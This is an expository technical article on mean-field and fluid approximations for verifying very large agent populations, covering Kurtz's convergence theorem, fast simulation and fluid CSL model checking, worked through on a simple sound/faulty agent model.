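# Mean-field and fluid approximations for verifying very large agent populations

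## Large populations of agents and the limits of exact checking

Mean-field and fluid approximations predict how a very large number of similar, interacting agents will behave as a group. Epidemiologists use them for infections, and engineers use them for traffic on computer networks. More recently, computer scientists have used them in formal verification, which tries to prove that a system has the properties its designers want. The agents may be computers, molecules, animals in a habitat, or AI agents at work inside one company. Examining every situation the group could get into works well for ten agents but often fails for a thousand. The approximations instead use a few differential equations to track the fraction of agents in each condition.

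### Model checking

Model checking automatically and exhaustively examines what a system can do. Hillston (2015), in *A Fluid Approach to Model Checking*, gives its two inputs as a description of the system and one or more properties in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". A program uses the description to build a graph of all the states the system can be in and the steps between them, then works through the graph and reports whether the property holds. Suppose a crossing has two traffic lights, each red or green. The system has four states, and the property is that the two lights are never green together. The program follows every possible step from the starting state, looking for a path to the state where both lights are green. If it finds one, the designer gets that path as a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds in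 every run of the model, which a sample of test runs could not establish.

Stochastic model checking handles properties that involve probability and time. In this method, each step in the graph also has a rate, which determines how soon it tends to happen. The properties are usually written in Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), which can express statements such as "with probability at most 0.2, a fault occurs within 2 time units". To check this statement, a program removes every step out of a faulty state, so that a run that reaches a fault stays there, and computes the probability of being in a faulty state at time 2. The answer is exact apart from numerical rounding, but the program has to store a number for every state of the system. Hillston contrasts this with statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and estimates the probability from them.

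### Population Markov chains

Checking a group of agents requires a model of the group. *Checking Individual Agent Behaviours in Markov Population Models by Fluid Approximation* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2013) describes the standard one, a population Markov chain. Each of N agents is in one of a few local states, such as idle or busy. The model treats agents in the same local state as interchangeable, so it records only how many agents are in each state. These counts change at random times, when agents act or interact. Each such event moves a small number of agents, usually one or two, from one local state to another, and this number does not depend on N. The rate of each event may depend on the current counts. The chain is "Markov" because the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current counts, not on earlier ones.

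A rate is the average number of times an event happens per unit of time. An event with rate r happens after a random waiting time whose average is 1/r, and in a very short interval of length dt it happens with probability about r·dt. When several events are possible, the total rate at which events happen is the sum of their rates, and each event comes first with probability proportional to its own rate.

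The smallest interesting example has two local states. Each of N agents is sound or faulty. A faulty agent recovers at rate 1, so a fault lasts one time unit on average. A sound agent becomes faulty at rate 2 times the faulty fraction of the population. One way to picture the second rule is that each faulty agent contacts randomly chosen agents at rate 2, and any sound agent it reaches becomes faulty. Call this the sound/faulty model, and write F for the number of faulty agents. The model has just two events:

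- Recovery lowers F by one, at total rate F.
- Spread raises F by one, at total rate 2 × (N − F) × F/N.

With 1,000 agents of which 100 are faulty, recovery has rate 100 and spread has rate 2 × 900 × 0.1 = 180. The next event comes after 1/280 of a time unit on average, and it is a new fault with probability 180/280, about 0.64. A new fault raises F to 101, and the next event then depends on the updated rates of 101 for recovery and about 181.6 for spread.

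The spread rule has the same form as the infection rule in Bortolussi and Hillston's example, a worm in a network of N computers. There the infection rate is a constant divided by N, times the number of susceptible computers, times the number of infected computers that are actively sending the worm. Without the division by N, a sound agent in a population of 30,000 would run thirty times the risk of a sound agent in a population of 1,000 with the same faulty fraction, and results for one population size would be of little use for predicting the behavior of another.

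*Fluid Model Checking* (Bortolussi and Hillston, 2012) divides every count by the population size N so that populations of different sizes can be compared. The result is the occupancy measure, a vector of the fractions of agents in each local state. A population of 1,000 agents with 50 faulty and one of 30,000 with 1,500 faulty both have the occupancy measure (0.95 sound, 0.05 faulty).

In its basic form, a model of this kind assumes that N is constant, though Bortolussi and Hillston note that events for the birth and death of agents can lift that restriction. It also assumes that agents of one kind all follow the same rules, and in the sound/faulty model any agent can affect any other. Each agent is a finite state machine, which describes a network server much more naturally than an AI agent whose next action depends on thousands of words of context. For such an AI agent, "faulty" is a label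 that the modeller chooses, and only experiments can show whether it predicts anything.

### How fast the number of states grows

A program that tracks every agent separately has to deal with $n^N$ joint configurations, where n is the number of local states and N is the number of agents. The worm model has four local states (susceptible, infected but dormant, infected and active, and patched), so a network of 1,000 computers has $4^{1000}$ joint configurations. This number has 603 digits, so no computer could list all the configurations.

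Counting helps enormously, and it costs nothing in accuracy. Two configurations that differ only in which computers have the worm have the same rates for all future changes in the counts, so a program can merge them and still compute the right probabilities for any property of the counts. What remains is the number of ways to split N agents among n local states. Picture the agents as a row of N dots with n − 1 dividers placed among them: the dots before the first divider are in local state 1, the dots between the first and second dividers are in local state 2, and so on. Every placement of the dividers is one set of counts, which gives

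$$\binom{N+n-1}{n-1}$$

possibilities. For four local states and 1,000 agents this is 167,668,501, or about 168 million. For ten local states it is about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$.

| Local states | Joint configurations, 1,000 agents | Sets of counts, 1,000 agents | Sets of counts, 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $10^{301}$ | 1,001 | 30,001 |
| 4 | about $10^{602}$ | 167,668,501 | about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ |
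| 10 | $10^{1000}$ | about $2.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about $5.4 \times 10^{34}$ |

A check with 168 million states is feasible, since storing one 8-byte number per state takes about 1.3 gigabytes. With ten local states instead of four, the same population would need about 23 billion terabytes. Computing time is also a problem. The standard algorithm, uniformization, replaces continuous time with discrete steps whose rate must be at least the highest total event rate in the model, which grows in proportion to the number of agents, N. Doubling N in a four-state model gives roughly eight times as many states and twice as many steps, so about sixteen times as much arithmetic.

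Having several kinds of agent increases the number of global states further, because an agent's kind is part of its local state. Bortolussi and Hillston's *Fluid Model Checking* uses a client-server system in which clients have four local states and servers have another four. Five hundred clients can divide among their four states in about 21 million ways, and so can five hundred servers, which allows up to $4.4 \times 10^{14}$ combinations for the same total of 1,000 agents. Computer scientists call this growth state space explosion. Bortolussi and Hillston point out that it affects existing tools most when populations are large, which is also when they expect a fluid approximation to be most useful.

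The sound/faulty model avoids these problems because it has only N + 1 states. A laptop can solve it exactly for thousands of agents, which makes it a convenient test case for measuring an approximation's error.

Some populations of AI agents are already large enough for these numbers to matter. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published figures on its own operations, including its oversight of AI agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, also gives the figure of 30,000. This is Anthropic's own count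 for one platform, and it does not measure how much the agents affect one another, which someone building a population model would need to know.

Two later sources track the growth of this workforce, though neither counts agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) describes a stock-market filing that appears to show the value of the company's internal use of its Claude models, at customer prices, rising more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. The count of 30,000 agents therefore remains the figure to use, though given this growth it may already be low.

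### Proofs for every population size

Even a successful exhaustive check covers only one population size N, so an operator whose population changes from hour to hour would have to repeat it for every size that might occur. An exact parameterized proof avoids this repetition by showing that a property holds for every number of agents and every run of the model.

Some such proofs are short. In the sound/faulty model, a population with no faulty agents never acquires one, because spread is the only event that creates a fault and its rate, 2 × (N − F) × F/N, is zero when F is zero. This holds for every population size N.

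Another approach is to find a cutoff, a size such that checking systems up to it is enough to decide whether a property holds at every size. For example, suppose the property is that a sound/faulty population with one faulty agent at the start never has two faulty agents at once. This is true for N = 1, since there is no other agent to corrupt, but false for N = 2 and every larger N. The cutoff is therefore 2, and checking only N = 1 would give the wrong answer for larger populations. Proving that a particular size is a cutoff is the hard part, and after that ordinary model checking of a few small systems is enough. For processes that pass a single token around a ring, researchers have proved cutoffs of five processes or fewer for several common types of property.

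Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary family of systems and an arbitrary property and always determine correctly whether the property holds at every size. The idea of the proof is to take any computer program and design a family of systems in which the system with N agents runs the program for N steps and sets a flag if the program halts. The flag remains unset for every N exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for all programs. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular systems or algorithms for restricted families, but someone with a new population model has no assurance that any automatic method will give an answer.

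Cutoffs also suit yes-or-no properties better than probabilities. Whether two agents can ever be faulty at the same time has the same answer for every N of at least 2. But if the sound/faulty model starts with 10% of the agents faulty, the probability that more than 60% are faulty at some moment in the next 5 time units is above zero for every population of two or more, and it shrinks towards zero as the population grows without reaching it. No single population size therefore gives the exact probability for all larger ones. The limit is easy to compute because the faulty fraction then follows a differential equation in one variable.

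## How a growing population converges to a differential equation

In the sound/faulty model, every event changes the faulty fraction x = F/N by 1/N. Spread raises x by 1/N at total rate 2Nx(1 − x), and recovery lowers it by 1/N at total rate Nx. Multiplying each change by its rate and adding the results gives the drift, the average speed at which x moves from its current value:

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot 2Nx(1-x) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\cdot Nx \;=\; 2x(1-x) - x.$$

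The population size N cancels out of the drift, so with 10% of agents faulty, the faulty fraction drifts upwards at 0.08 per time unit in a population of 1,000 or 30,000. *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (Darling and Norris, 2008) applies the same method to examples including a queue and a gunfight between two gangs. With more than two local states, the drift is a vector with one entry for each state.

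The fluid approximation ignores the randomness and lets x move smoothly at the speed of the drift:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x) - x = x(1-2x).$$

This equation has an exact solution. Dividing by x(1 − 2x) and integrating gives x/(1 − 2x) = Ce^t for some constant C. If 1% of the agents are faulty at the start, C = 0.01/0.98 = 1/98, and solving for x gives

$$x(t) = \frac{0.5}{1+49e^{-t}}.$$

The faulty fraction is 2.6% after one time unit, 6.6% after two and 37.6% after five. It then levels off just below 50%, where spread and recovery balance.

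### Kurtz's theorem

Replacing the random model with a differential equation needs a justification, since each run of the model follows a different, jagged path. In 1970 the mathematician Thomas Kurtz studied when this is legitimate in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes*. He noted that biologists, chemists and physicists already used differential equations for processes that are discrete and random. A second paper, in 1971, described the fluctuations around the equation's solution.

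Bortolussi and Hillston state the theorem for a sequence of population models, one for each N, under these conditions:

- Each event involves a fixed number of agents, so it moves the occupancy measure by an amount of order 1/N.
- The rate of each event grows in proportion to N. More exactly, the rate divided by N approaches a bounded function of the occupancy measure that does not depend on N.
- These limiting functions are Lipschitz, and so is the drift F that they produce. This means that there is a constant L such that the drifts at any two points x and y differ by at most L times the distance between x and y.
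- As N grows, the starting occupancy measure approaches some point x(0).

The theorem is that for any fixed time T and any tolerance ε > 0,

$$P\left(\sup_{0\le t\le T}\lVert X^N(t)-x(t)\rVert>\varepsilon\right)\to 0 \quad\text{as } N\to\infty.$$

Here X^N(t) is the occupancy measure of the N agents, and x(t) is the fluid limit, the solution of dx/dt = F(x). The supremum is the largest gap between them up to time T, so the theorem covers the whole path, not just its endpoint. In the example, if each population starts with 1% of its agents faulty, the probability that the faulty fraction differs from the solved curve by more than two percentage points at any time up to T = 5 tends to zero as N grows.

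The order of the choices matters because the theorem holds for a fixed T as N grows. Suppose that every population starts with exactly one faulty agent. The starting fraction, 1/N, approaches zero, so the fluid limit has no faults at any time. In an actual population of a million, the single fault dies out about half the time. Otherwise it multiplies and reaches a sizeable share of the agents after roughly 14 time units (the natural logarithm of a million). This is consistent with the theorem because, for any fixed T, the faults reach that share only after T once N is large enough. An operator with one particular N therefore can't use the theorem alone to predict what happens over a long period.

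### Why the randomness averages out

The proof is short enough to follow in full. It starts by splitting the path of the population into three parts:

$$X^N(t) = X^N(0) + \int_0^t F(X^N(s))\,ds + M(t).$$

The occupancy measure at time t equals its initial value, plus the accumulated drift, plus a noise term M(t). The noise is the difference between the jumps that happened and the jumps expected on average. It is a martingale, meaning that its expected future change is zero whatever has happened so far.

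Each jump of a martingale adds its squared size to the variance. An event in the sound/faulty model has size 1/N, so it adds 1/N². Events happen at total rate Nx + 2Nx(1 − x), which is at most 1.125N, so the variance over a period T is at most 1.125T/N. In general it is at most cT/N for some constant c. Quadrupling the population therefore halves the typical size of the noise. Darling and Norris contrast this with a scaling in which jumps of size 1/√N and mean zero happen at a rate of order N. Each jump then adds 1/N, which the rate cancels, so the variance does not shrink and the limit remains random.

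The noise must be small at every time up to T, not only at T. Because the noise is a martingale, Doob's inequality bounds the expected value of its largest square up to time T by four times its expected square at time T.

The remaining worry is feedback. If noise pushes the faulty fraction slightly above the fluid limit, the population's drift from then on differs from the drift of the fluid limit, and the gap may widen without any further noise. The Lipschitz condition limits this effect, because a gap of size g changes the drift by at most Lg. The gap can therefore grow no faster than a debt with continuously compounded interest at rate L. Grönwall's inequality is the exact form of this argument, and it gives

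$$\sup_{t\le T}\lVert X^N(t)-x(t)\rVert \;\le\; \left(\lVert X^N(0)-x(0)\rVert+\sup_{t\le T}\lVert M(t)\rVert\right)e^{LT}.$$

If the population starts exactly at x(0), the bound on the noise turns this into an explicit probability:

$$P\left(\sup_{t\le T}\lVert X^N(t)-x(t)\rVert>\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{4cT\,e^{2LT}}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

For fixed T and ε, the right-hand side goes to zero as N grows, which proves the theorem. Darling and Norris give a more general version that allows an inexact start and a drift that only approximates F. They split the permitted error equally among these two sources and the noise. They also replace Doob's inequality with a sharper one to obtain error probabilities that fall exponentially in N.

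The factor e^(LT) can make the bound far larger than the real error, because the Lipschitz constant L depends on the size of the drift's slope but not its sign. In the sound/faulty model the slope is 1 − 4x, which lies between 1 and −3, so L = 3. Where the slope is near −3, nearby paths approach each other quickly, but the proof treats this strong pull towards the fluid limit as a push away from it.

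Without the Lipschitz condition, populations whose starting fractions converge to the same value can have different limits. Suppose that agents never recover and that new faults appear at total rate N√x, so that the drift is √x. The slope of √x grows without bound near zero, so no constant L exists. The equation dx/dt = √x then has more than one solution starting from zero, including x = 0 and x = t²/4. A large population with no faults at the start stays at zero. A large population with a single fault has a starting fraction of 1/N, which also approaches zero, but it follows t²/4 because the first new fault arrives at rate √N and the rest follow quickly.

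### Agents that move in step

Many computer systems run in discrete time slots. *A Class Of Mean Field Interaction Models for Computer and Communication Systems* (Benaïm and Le Boudec, 2008) classifies models of such systems by their intensity, which is roughly the expected number of moves per agent in one slot. If one randomly chosen agent acts in each slot, the intensity is 1/N. The occupancy measure then changes very little in any one slot, and N slots make up one unit of continuous time. If the intensity goes to zero as N grows, the limit is again a differential equation.

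Benaïm and Le Boudec allow agents' actions to depend on one another, provided that the model depends smoothly on the occupancy measure and that the mean square of the number of moving agents stays within a constant factor of (N × intensity)². Groups of two agents can meet in each slot, and so can groups of about √N. Larger groups weaken the guarantee because the bound on the mean square of the noise is proportional to the intensity, which rises with group size. The typical error is at most of order N^(−1/4) for groups of √N and N^(−1/2) for pairs, or about 3% and 0.1% in a population of a million, ignoring constants. The mean-square condition fails if all N agents move together with probability 1/N per slot and otherwise none do, because the average number of moving agents is one but the mean square is N.

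If every agent may move in every slot, the intensity does not go to zero, so the limit is not a differential equation. Le Boudec, McDonald and Mundinger (2007), in *A Generic Mean Field Convergence Result for Systems of Interacting Objects*, proved that the occupancy measure then converges to a deterministic system in discrete time, even when an agent's transition probabilities depend on past as well as present occupancy measures. Latella, Loreti and Massink (2013), in *On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking*, use this setting for a model checker. At each tick of a shared clock, every agent either makes a transition or stays in its current state, and a difference equation gives the occupancy measure at the next tick.

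A synchronous version of the sound/faulty model shows the difference. Let each tick last 0.1 time units. At each tick a faulty agent recovers with probability 0.1, and a sound agent becomes faulty with probability 0.2 times the current faulty fraction. The limit is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.2\,x_k(1-x_k) - 0.1\,x_k.$$

Starting from 1%, ten ticks give a faulty fraction of 2.52%, whereas the differential equation gives 2.63% after one time unit. Increasing N does not remove this gap, because in the synchronous model an agent that becomes faulty during a tick cannot affect anyone until the next tick. The choice of equation should therefore depend on whether the system's agents update synchronously.

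The proof is also simpler here. Given the current fraction, the agents move independently, so the next fraction differs from its expected value by a random amount with standard deviation at most 1/(2√N). Each tick multiplies any gap between the actual fraction and the mean-field prediction by at most a constant Λ, then adds noise of this size. After K ticks, the gap is at most the largest noise in any one tick times 1 + Λ + … + Λ^(K−1). This sum corresponds to e^(LT).

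### Rates with a threshold

A drift can have corners and still be Lipschitz. In Bortolussi and Hillston's client-server model, requests happen at a rate proportional to the smaller of the number of waiting clients and the number of free servers. The slope of this rate changes abruptly where the two numbers are equal, but the rate is still Lipschitz, so the theorem applies.

Alarms and limits often make rates jump. Suppose that a monitor watches the sound/faulty population and raises the recovery rate from 1 to 3 whenever more than 30% of the agents are faulty. The drift is +0.12 just below the threshold and −0.48 just above it. Bortolussi and Hillston note that one can restrict the theorem to a region and use it to estimate when the population leaves that region. The original equation therefore remains valid until x reaches 0.3, at about t = 4.3. After that the equation has no solution in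 the ordinary sense, because the drift pushes x back toward 0.3 from both sides.

Mathematicians handle such cases with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted speeds at each point instead of a single one. At the threshold, the set contains every speed from −0.48 to +0.12, including zero, so the solution stays at 0.3. A large population repeatedly crosses the threshold in tiny steps and spends about a fifth of its time above it, because the two drifts then cancel (0.2 × 0.48 = 0.8 × 0.12).

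Another discontinuity lies at the edge of the range of possible fractions. Bortolussi and Hillston describe two kinds of agent, P and Q, whose joint action has a rate that depends on the number of Q agents but only on whether at least one P agent is available. If there is one P agent and the number of Q agents grows with N, the P agent leaves its state at a rate that goes to infinity. In the limit it spends no time in that state, so the modeller has to remove the state from the model.

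### Several classes of agents

Because an agent's class is part of its local state, the theorem applies unchanged to populations with several classes if the number of classes stays fixed and the fraction of agents in each class converges as N grows.

Replacing the classes with a single average agent can give badly wrong results. Suppose 80% of the agents recover at rate 1 and the other 20% at rate 4, while spread works as before. The average recovery rate is 1.6, and a single equation with that rate levels off with 20% of the agents faulty. With one equation for each class, the total levels off at about 37%. The slow agents account for most of the faults, so faulty agents recover at an average rate well below 1.6.

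### Sparse contact networks

In the sound/faulty model, any agent can affect any other. If agents have fixed contacts instead, the fraction of faulty agents may no longer determine what happens next. As an extreme example, suppose the population is divided into pairs and each faulty agent contacts only its partner, still at rate 2. If 1% of the agents are faulty at the start, the faulty fraction can never exceed 2%, because faults cannot spread beyond the pairs in which they began. The fluid limit of the fully mixed model gives 37.6% at time 5, and increasing N does not close this gap. Treating each pair as a single agent with its own local states solves the problem in this case.

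Networks with many contacts lie between these extremes, and *The effects of initial conditions on the accuracy of mean-field approximations* (Dionigi and Keliger, 2025) works out how many contacts are enough. Its networks are random, with a fixed number of communities that each contain at least a constant share of the N agents. The probability that two agents are in contact depends only on their communities, and d is the expected average number of contacts per agent. The influence of each contact shrinks as d grows, so the total pressure on an agent stays about the same. The approximation is a set of differential equations for each community.

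If the agents' initial states are independent given the network, the typical gap between the real fractions and the solution of these equations is at most of order 1/√d. If the agents within each community also start with nearly the same probabilities of being in each state, the bound improves to the larger of 1/d and 1/√N. Dionigi and Keliger give examples that attain each of these orders, so neither bound can be improved in general. The proofs assume that d grows at least as fast as some power of N, which rules out, for example, networks where everyone has four contacts however large the population is.

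The size of d matters because an agent's contacts are a sample of the population. If 10% of all agents are faulty, an agent with 20 contacts has two faulty ones on average, but it may easily have none or five. When the start is homogeneous, these deviations largely cancel, since some agents have more faulty contacts than average and others have fewer. An adversary who knew the whole network could choose a start in which the deviations all went in the same direction. Dionigi and Keliger argue that an adversary who explores the network only locally, from neighbour to neighbour, could not produce this worst case.

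For 30,000 agents with 20 contacts each, 1/√N is about 0.006 but 1/d is 0.05, so the network contributes more error than the finite population does. The two terms become equal at about 173 contacts per agent. These figures leave out constants that depend on the model and the time period, so they show only how the error scales.

### Influential agents and common noise

Kurtz's theorem relies on every agent having little influence. Suppose instead that one agent, a supervisor, sets the conditions for all the others by switching at random between two modes. In lax mode faults spread at rate 2, as before, and in strict mode they spread at rate 0.5. The supervisor's mode is not a fraction of the population, and each switch changes the drift of the entire population by an amount that does not shrink as N grows.

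The limit depends on how fast the supervisor switches. If it switches at a rate proportional to N and spends half its time in each mode, it goes through both modes many times before the faulty fraction changes noticeably. The agents then respond to the average spread rate of 1.25, and the limit is an ordinary differential equation in which the faulty fraction reaches 3.1% at time 5. Benaïm and Le Boudec prove a result of this kind for a shared resource, such as a radio channel that is idle or busy, whose number of states does not grow with N. For each occupancy measure, they average the drift over the long-run proportions of time the resource spends in each state. Kang, Kurtz and Popovic, in *Central Limit Theorems and Diffusion Approximations for Multiscale Markov Chain Models*, point out that differential equations can arise from averaging fast fluctuations as well as from scaling up a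 system.

If the supervisor switches only once in ten time units on average, averaging over its modes does not work. With probability e^(−0.5), about 61%, it stays in its initial mode until time 5. If that mode is lax, 37.6% of the agents are faulty then, and if it is strict, fewer than 0.1% are. *Piecewise-Deterministic Markov Processes as Limits of Markov Jump Processes* (Franz, Liebscher and Zeiser, 2012) proves a convergence theorem for systems in which some quantities scale with N and others do not. The limit follows a differential equation between random switching times, so it is random even though the population is infinite.

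Common noise is a random influence that hits all agents at once and need not come from any of them. Suppose the agents share a piece of software, updates arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 per time unit, and each update immediately makes a fifth of the sound agents faulty. The resulting jumps in the faulty fraction stay the same size as N grows, instead of shrinking like 1/N, so their contribution to the variance of the noise does not shrink either. The faulty fraction reaches 37.6% if no update arrives before time 5, and about 48% if a single update arrives at time 2.

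The monograph *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) makes common noise central to its models because it can keep agents correlated even in the infinite-population limit. A weaker form of the law of large numbers still holds, in which the agents' individual randomness averages out and the population follows one predictable path once the timing of the updates is known. An analyst can therefore solve the fluid equation for each possible sequence of updates and weight the results by the sequences' probabilities. As N grows, the probability that more than 40% of the agents are faulty at time 5 tends to zero without common noise, but with these updates it tends to a value strictly between zero and one.

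## Checking the behaviour of one agent in a large population

Kurtz's theorem describes a population as a whole, but many practical questions concern one agent, such as how likely a particular client is to wait too long for a server. A single agent still behaves randomly in a large population. In the sound/faulty model, about 2.6% of the agents are faulty at time 1, but whether a particular agent is one of them is random. Only the combined influence of all the other agents on that agent becomes predictable as the population grows.

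### Fast simulation

The rate at which one agent undergoes an event is the event's total rate divided by the number of agents that could undergo it. Spread has total rate 2 × (N − F) × F/N, shared equally by the N − F sound agents, so each becomes faulty at rate 2F/N. Recovery has total rate F, shared equally by the F faulty agents, so each recovers at rate 1. The other agents therefore affect an agent only through the faulty fraction F/N, which stays close to the fluid limit x(t) when N is large. The fast simulation result allows x(t) to replace F/N, so in a very large population an agent behaves like a two-state Markov chain that moves from sound to faulty at rate 2x(t) and back at rate 1.

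Bortolussi and Hillston (2015), in *Model Checking Single Agent Behaviours by Fluid Approximation*, state the result for any fixed number k of agents. Let Z^N(t) be the states of k chosen agents in a population of N. Let z(t) be the states of k imaginary agents that move independently of one another, at rates computed from x(t). For any fixed time T,

$$P\left(Z^N(t)\neq z(t)\ \text{for some } t\le T\right)\to 0\quad\text{as } N\to\infty.$$

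The comparison requires the two processes to share their random numbers, so that they separate only when their rates differ. If F/N stays within 0.01 of x(t) for two time units, the two rates at which a sound agent becomes faulty differ by at most 0.02 during that time. The real agent and its imaginary copy then separate with probability at most 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. As N grows, the gap between F/N and x(t) shrinks, and so does this probability.

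The same argument applies to every property of the agent's path up to time T. If the two paths coincide with probability at least 1 − ε, their probabilities of having the property differ by at most ε. Bortolussi and Lanciani (2015) use this step in *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* to prove that their method converges.

When k is greater than one, the theorem also implies that the chosen agents become independent of one another in the limit. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. In a finite population the agents are not quite independent, since one may corrupt another. A particular faulty agent reaches a particular sound one at rate 2/N. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, so in a population of 30,000 the probability that one of the ten directly corrupts another within two time units is at most 90 × 2 × 2/30,000, or 1.2%. If we treat the agents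 as independent and each of ten sound agents stays sound for two time units with probability 0.887, all ten do so with probability 0.887^10, or about 0.30, which we can calculate without building a chain with 2^10 joint states.

The number k must stay fixed as N grows, so the theorem does not give the probability that more than 60% of all agents become faulty. Independence also fails under common noise, such as the random software updates of the previous section.

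Dividing by the number of agents in a state needs care when that number is small. In the client-server model, replies happen at total rate min(k_w C_w, k_rp S_rp), where C_w is the number of waiting clients, S_rp is the number of servers ready to reply, and k_w and k_rp are constants. Dividing by C_w gives the rate at which one waiting client gets its reply, min(k_w, k_rp S_rp/C_w). If this client is the only one waiting, the waiting fraction is zero in the limit, and the formula divides by zero. Bortolussi and Hillston set the rate to k_w in that case, if a positive fraction of servers is ready. Their general condition is that each limiting rate equals the fraction of agents in the source state times a Lipschitz function, which is the rate for one agent. The agents P and Q of the previous section violate this condition.

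### Why the agent's rates change with time

In the population Markov chain, rates depend on the current counts, not on the time. A single agent's state without the counts is not a Markov chain, because the agent's history gives information about the other agents. For example, an agent that has become faulty three times in quick succession is probably in a population with many faults, so its risk of another fault is higher than its current state alone would suggest. Adding the counts to the agent's state restores the Markov property but brings back the enormous state space.

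In the limit, the faulty fraction at each moment is a known number, so an agent's history adds nothing. The clock replaces the counts. The rate at which a sound agent becomes faulty is

$$2x(t)=\frac{1}{1+49e^{-t}}=\frac{e^t}{e^t+49},$$

which is 0.02 at time 0, 0.13 at time 2 and 0.75 at time 5. A Markov chain whose rates change with time in this way is time-inhomogeneous. The same question about the same state can have different answers at different times, which is the main complication in everything that follows.

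### Time-bounded CSL

Continuous Stochastic Logic builds complicated statements out of simple ones. Bortolussi and Hillston use its time-bounded part, in which a formula φ has one of five forms:

$$\varphi ::= a \;\mid\; \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; P_{\bowtie p}\!\left(X^{[T_1,T_2]}\varphi\right) \;\mid\; P_{\bowtie p}\!\left(\varphi_1\,U^{[T_1,T_2]}\varphi_2\right).$$

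The symbol ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, p is a probability, and the times satisfy 0 ≤ T1 ≤ T2 < ∞.

- The letter a is a label that the modeller attaches to some states, such as "faulty".
- The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not".
- The "next" formula, with X, concerns the agent's next jump. It is true if the probability that this jump happens between T1 and T2 time units from now, and leads to a state where φ is true, satisfies the comparison with p.
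- The "until" formula, with U, concerns reaching a goal safely. It is true if the comparison with p holds for the probability that φ2 is true at some moment between T1 and T2 time units from now and φ1 is true at every moment before it.

"With probability at most 0.2, a fault occurs within 2 time units" becomes

$$P_{\le 0.2}\left(\text{true}\;U^{[0,2]}\,\text{faulty}\right).$$

Since "true" holds in every state, the agent may pass through any states before it reaches a fault. Both time bounds are finite because the fast simulation result holds only up to a fixed time. Full CSL also has an operator for long-run behaviour. Bortolussi and Hillston leave it out, but remark that some models would allow it.

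### The algorithm on the sound/faulty model

Fluid model checking checks a CSL formula on the small chain for one agent instead of on the whole population. For example, it can check the formula above for an agent that is sound at time t0.

The calculation begins by solving the fluid equation, as the previous section did for this model. The solution has to cover every time that the formula involves, so for starting times up to 5 and a bound of 2 it must run to time 7. The next step is the agent's rate matrix. With the states in the order sound, faulty, it is

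$$Q(t)=\begin{pmatrix}-2x(t) & 2x(t)\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each off-diagonal entry is the rate of jumping from the row's state to the column's state, and the diagonal entries make each row sum to zero.

The algorithm then identifies the goal states, where φ2 is true, and the unsafe states, where φ1 is false. It makes both absorbing (impossible to leave) by setting their rows to zero. In this formula, "faulty" is the only goal state and no state is unsafe. Without this change, an agent that became faulty and recovered before the deadline would count as never having been faulty.

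The probabilities of the modified chain follow the Kolmogorov forward equation. If Π(t0, t) is the matrix of probabilities of being in each state at time t, given the state at time t0, then

$$\frac{\partial \Pi(t_0,t)}{\partial t}=\Pi(t_0,t)\,Q'(t),$$

where Q′ is the modified rate matrix. For the sound agent this reduces to one equation. Let s(t) be the probability that it is still sound at time t. Then ds/dt = −2x(t)s, with s(t0) = 1. Because e^t/(e^t + 49) is the derivative of ln(e^t + 49), the solution is s(t) = (e^(t0) + 49)/(e^t + 49). The probability of a fault within T time units is therefore

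$$1-\frac{e^{t_0}+49}{e^{t_0+T}+49}.$$

The last step compares this number with the threshold. For T = 2 and t0 = 0 the probability is 0.113, so the formula is true. As faults spread, the same agent faces more risk:

| Starting time | Probability of a fault within 2 time units | "At most 0.2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.113 | true |
| 1 | 0.251 | false |
| 2 | 0.456 | false |
| 3 | 0.650 | false |
| 5 | 0.828 | false |

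The formula turns false at about t0 = 0.69, where the probability equals 0.2.

Finding such switching times requires the probability as a function of the starting time. Solving the forward equation again for each starting time would be wasteful, so Bortolussi and Hillston move the whole time window instead:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Pi(t,t+T)=-Q'(t)\,\Pi(t,t+T)+\Pi(t,t+T)\,Q'(t+T).$$

In the example, the probability S that the agent stays sound throughout the window obeys dS/dt = 2S(x(t) − x(t + T)). Moving the window later removes the risk at its start and adds the larger risk at its end.

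If the time window of an until formula starts at T1 > 0, the calculation has two stages. Up to T1, only unsafe states are absorbing, because reaching the goal too early does not count. From T1 to T2, goal states are absorbing as well. For a next formula, the algorithm only needs to integrate, over the time window, the rate of jumping into a goal state multiplied by the probability that the agent has not yet jumped. For example, a faulty agent recovers within two time units with probability 1 − e^(−2), about 0.86, at any starting time, because its recovery rate is constant.

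### Formulas inside formulas

CSL allows a probability formula to appear inside another one. Let φ be the formula just checked, "the probability of a fault within 2 time units is at most 0.2". A sound agent satisfies φ until time 0.69 and never afterwards, while a faulty agent never satisfies it. The probability that an agent sound at time 0 reaches a state where φ is false within T time units therefore jumps at T = 0.69. Before then, the agent can reach such a state only by becoming faulty, which has a probability of 2.0% by time 0.69. At 0.69 the sound state also stops satisfying φ, so the probability jumps from 2.0% to 100%.

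The set of unsafe states can also change over time. Suppose φ has to hold until the agent becomes faulty. An agent that becomes faulty before time 0.69 meets this condition. If an agent is still sound at 0.69, its current state becomes unsafe and it fails the condition. The probability of meeting the condition therefore stops rising at 2.0%, however large T is.

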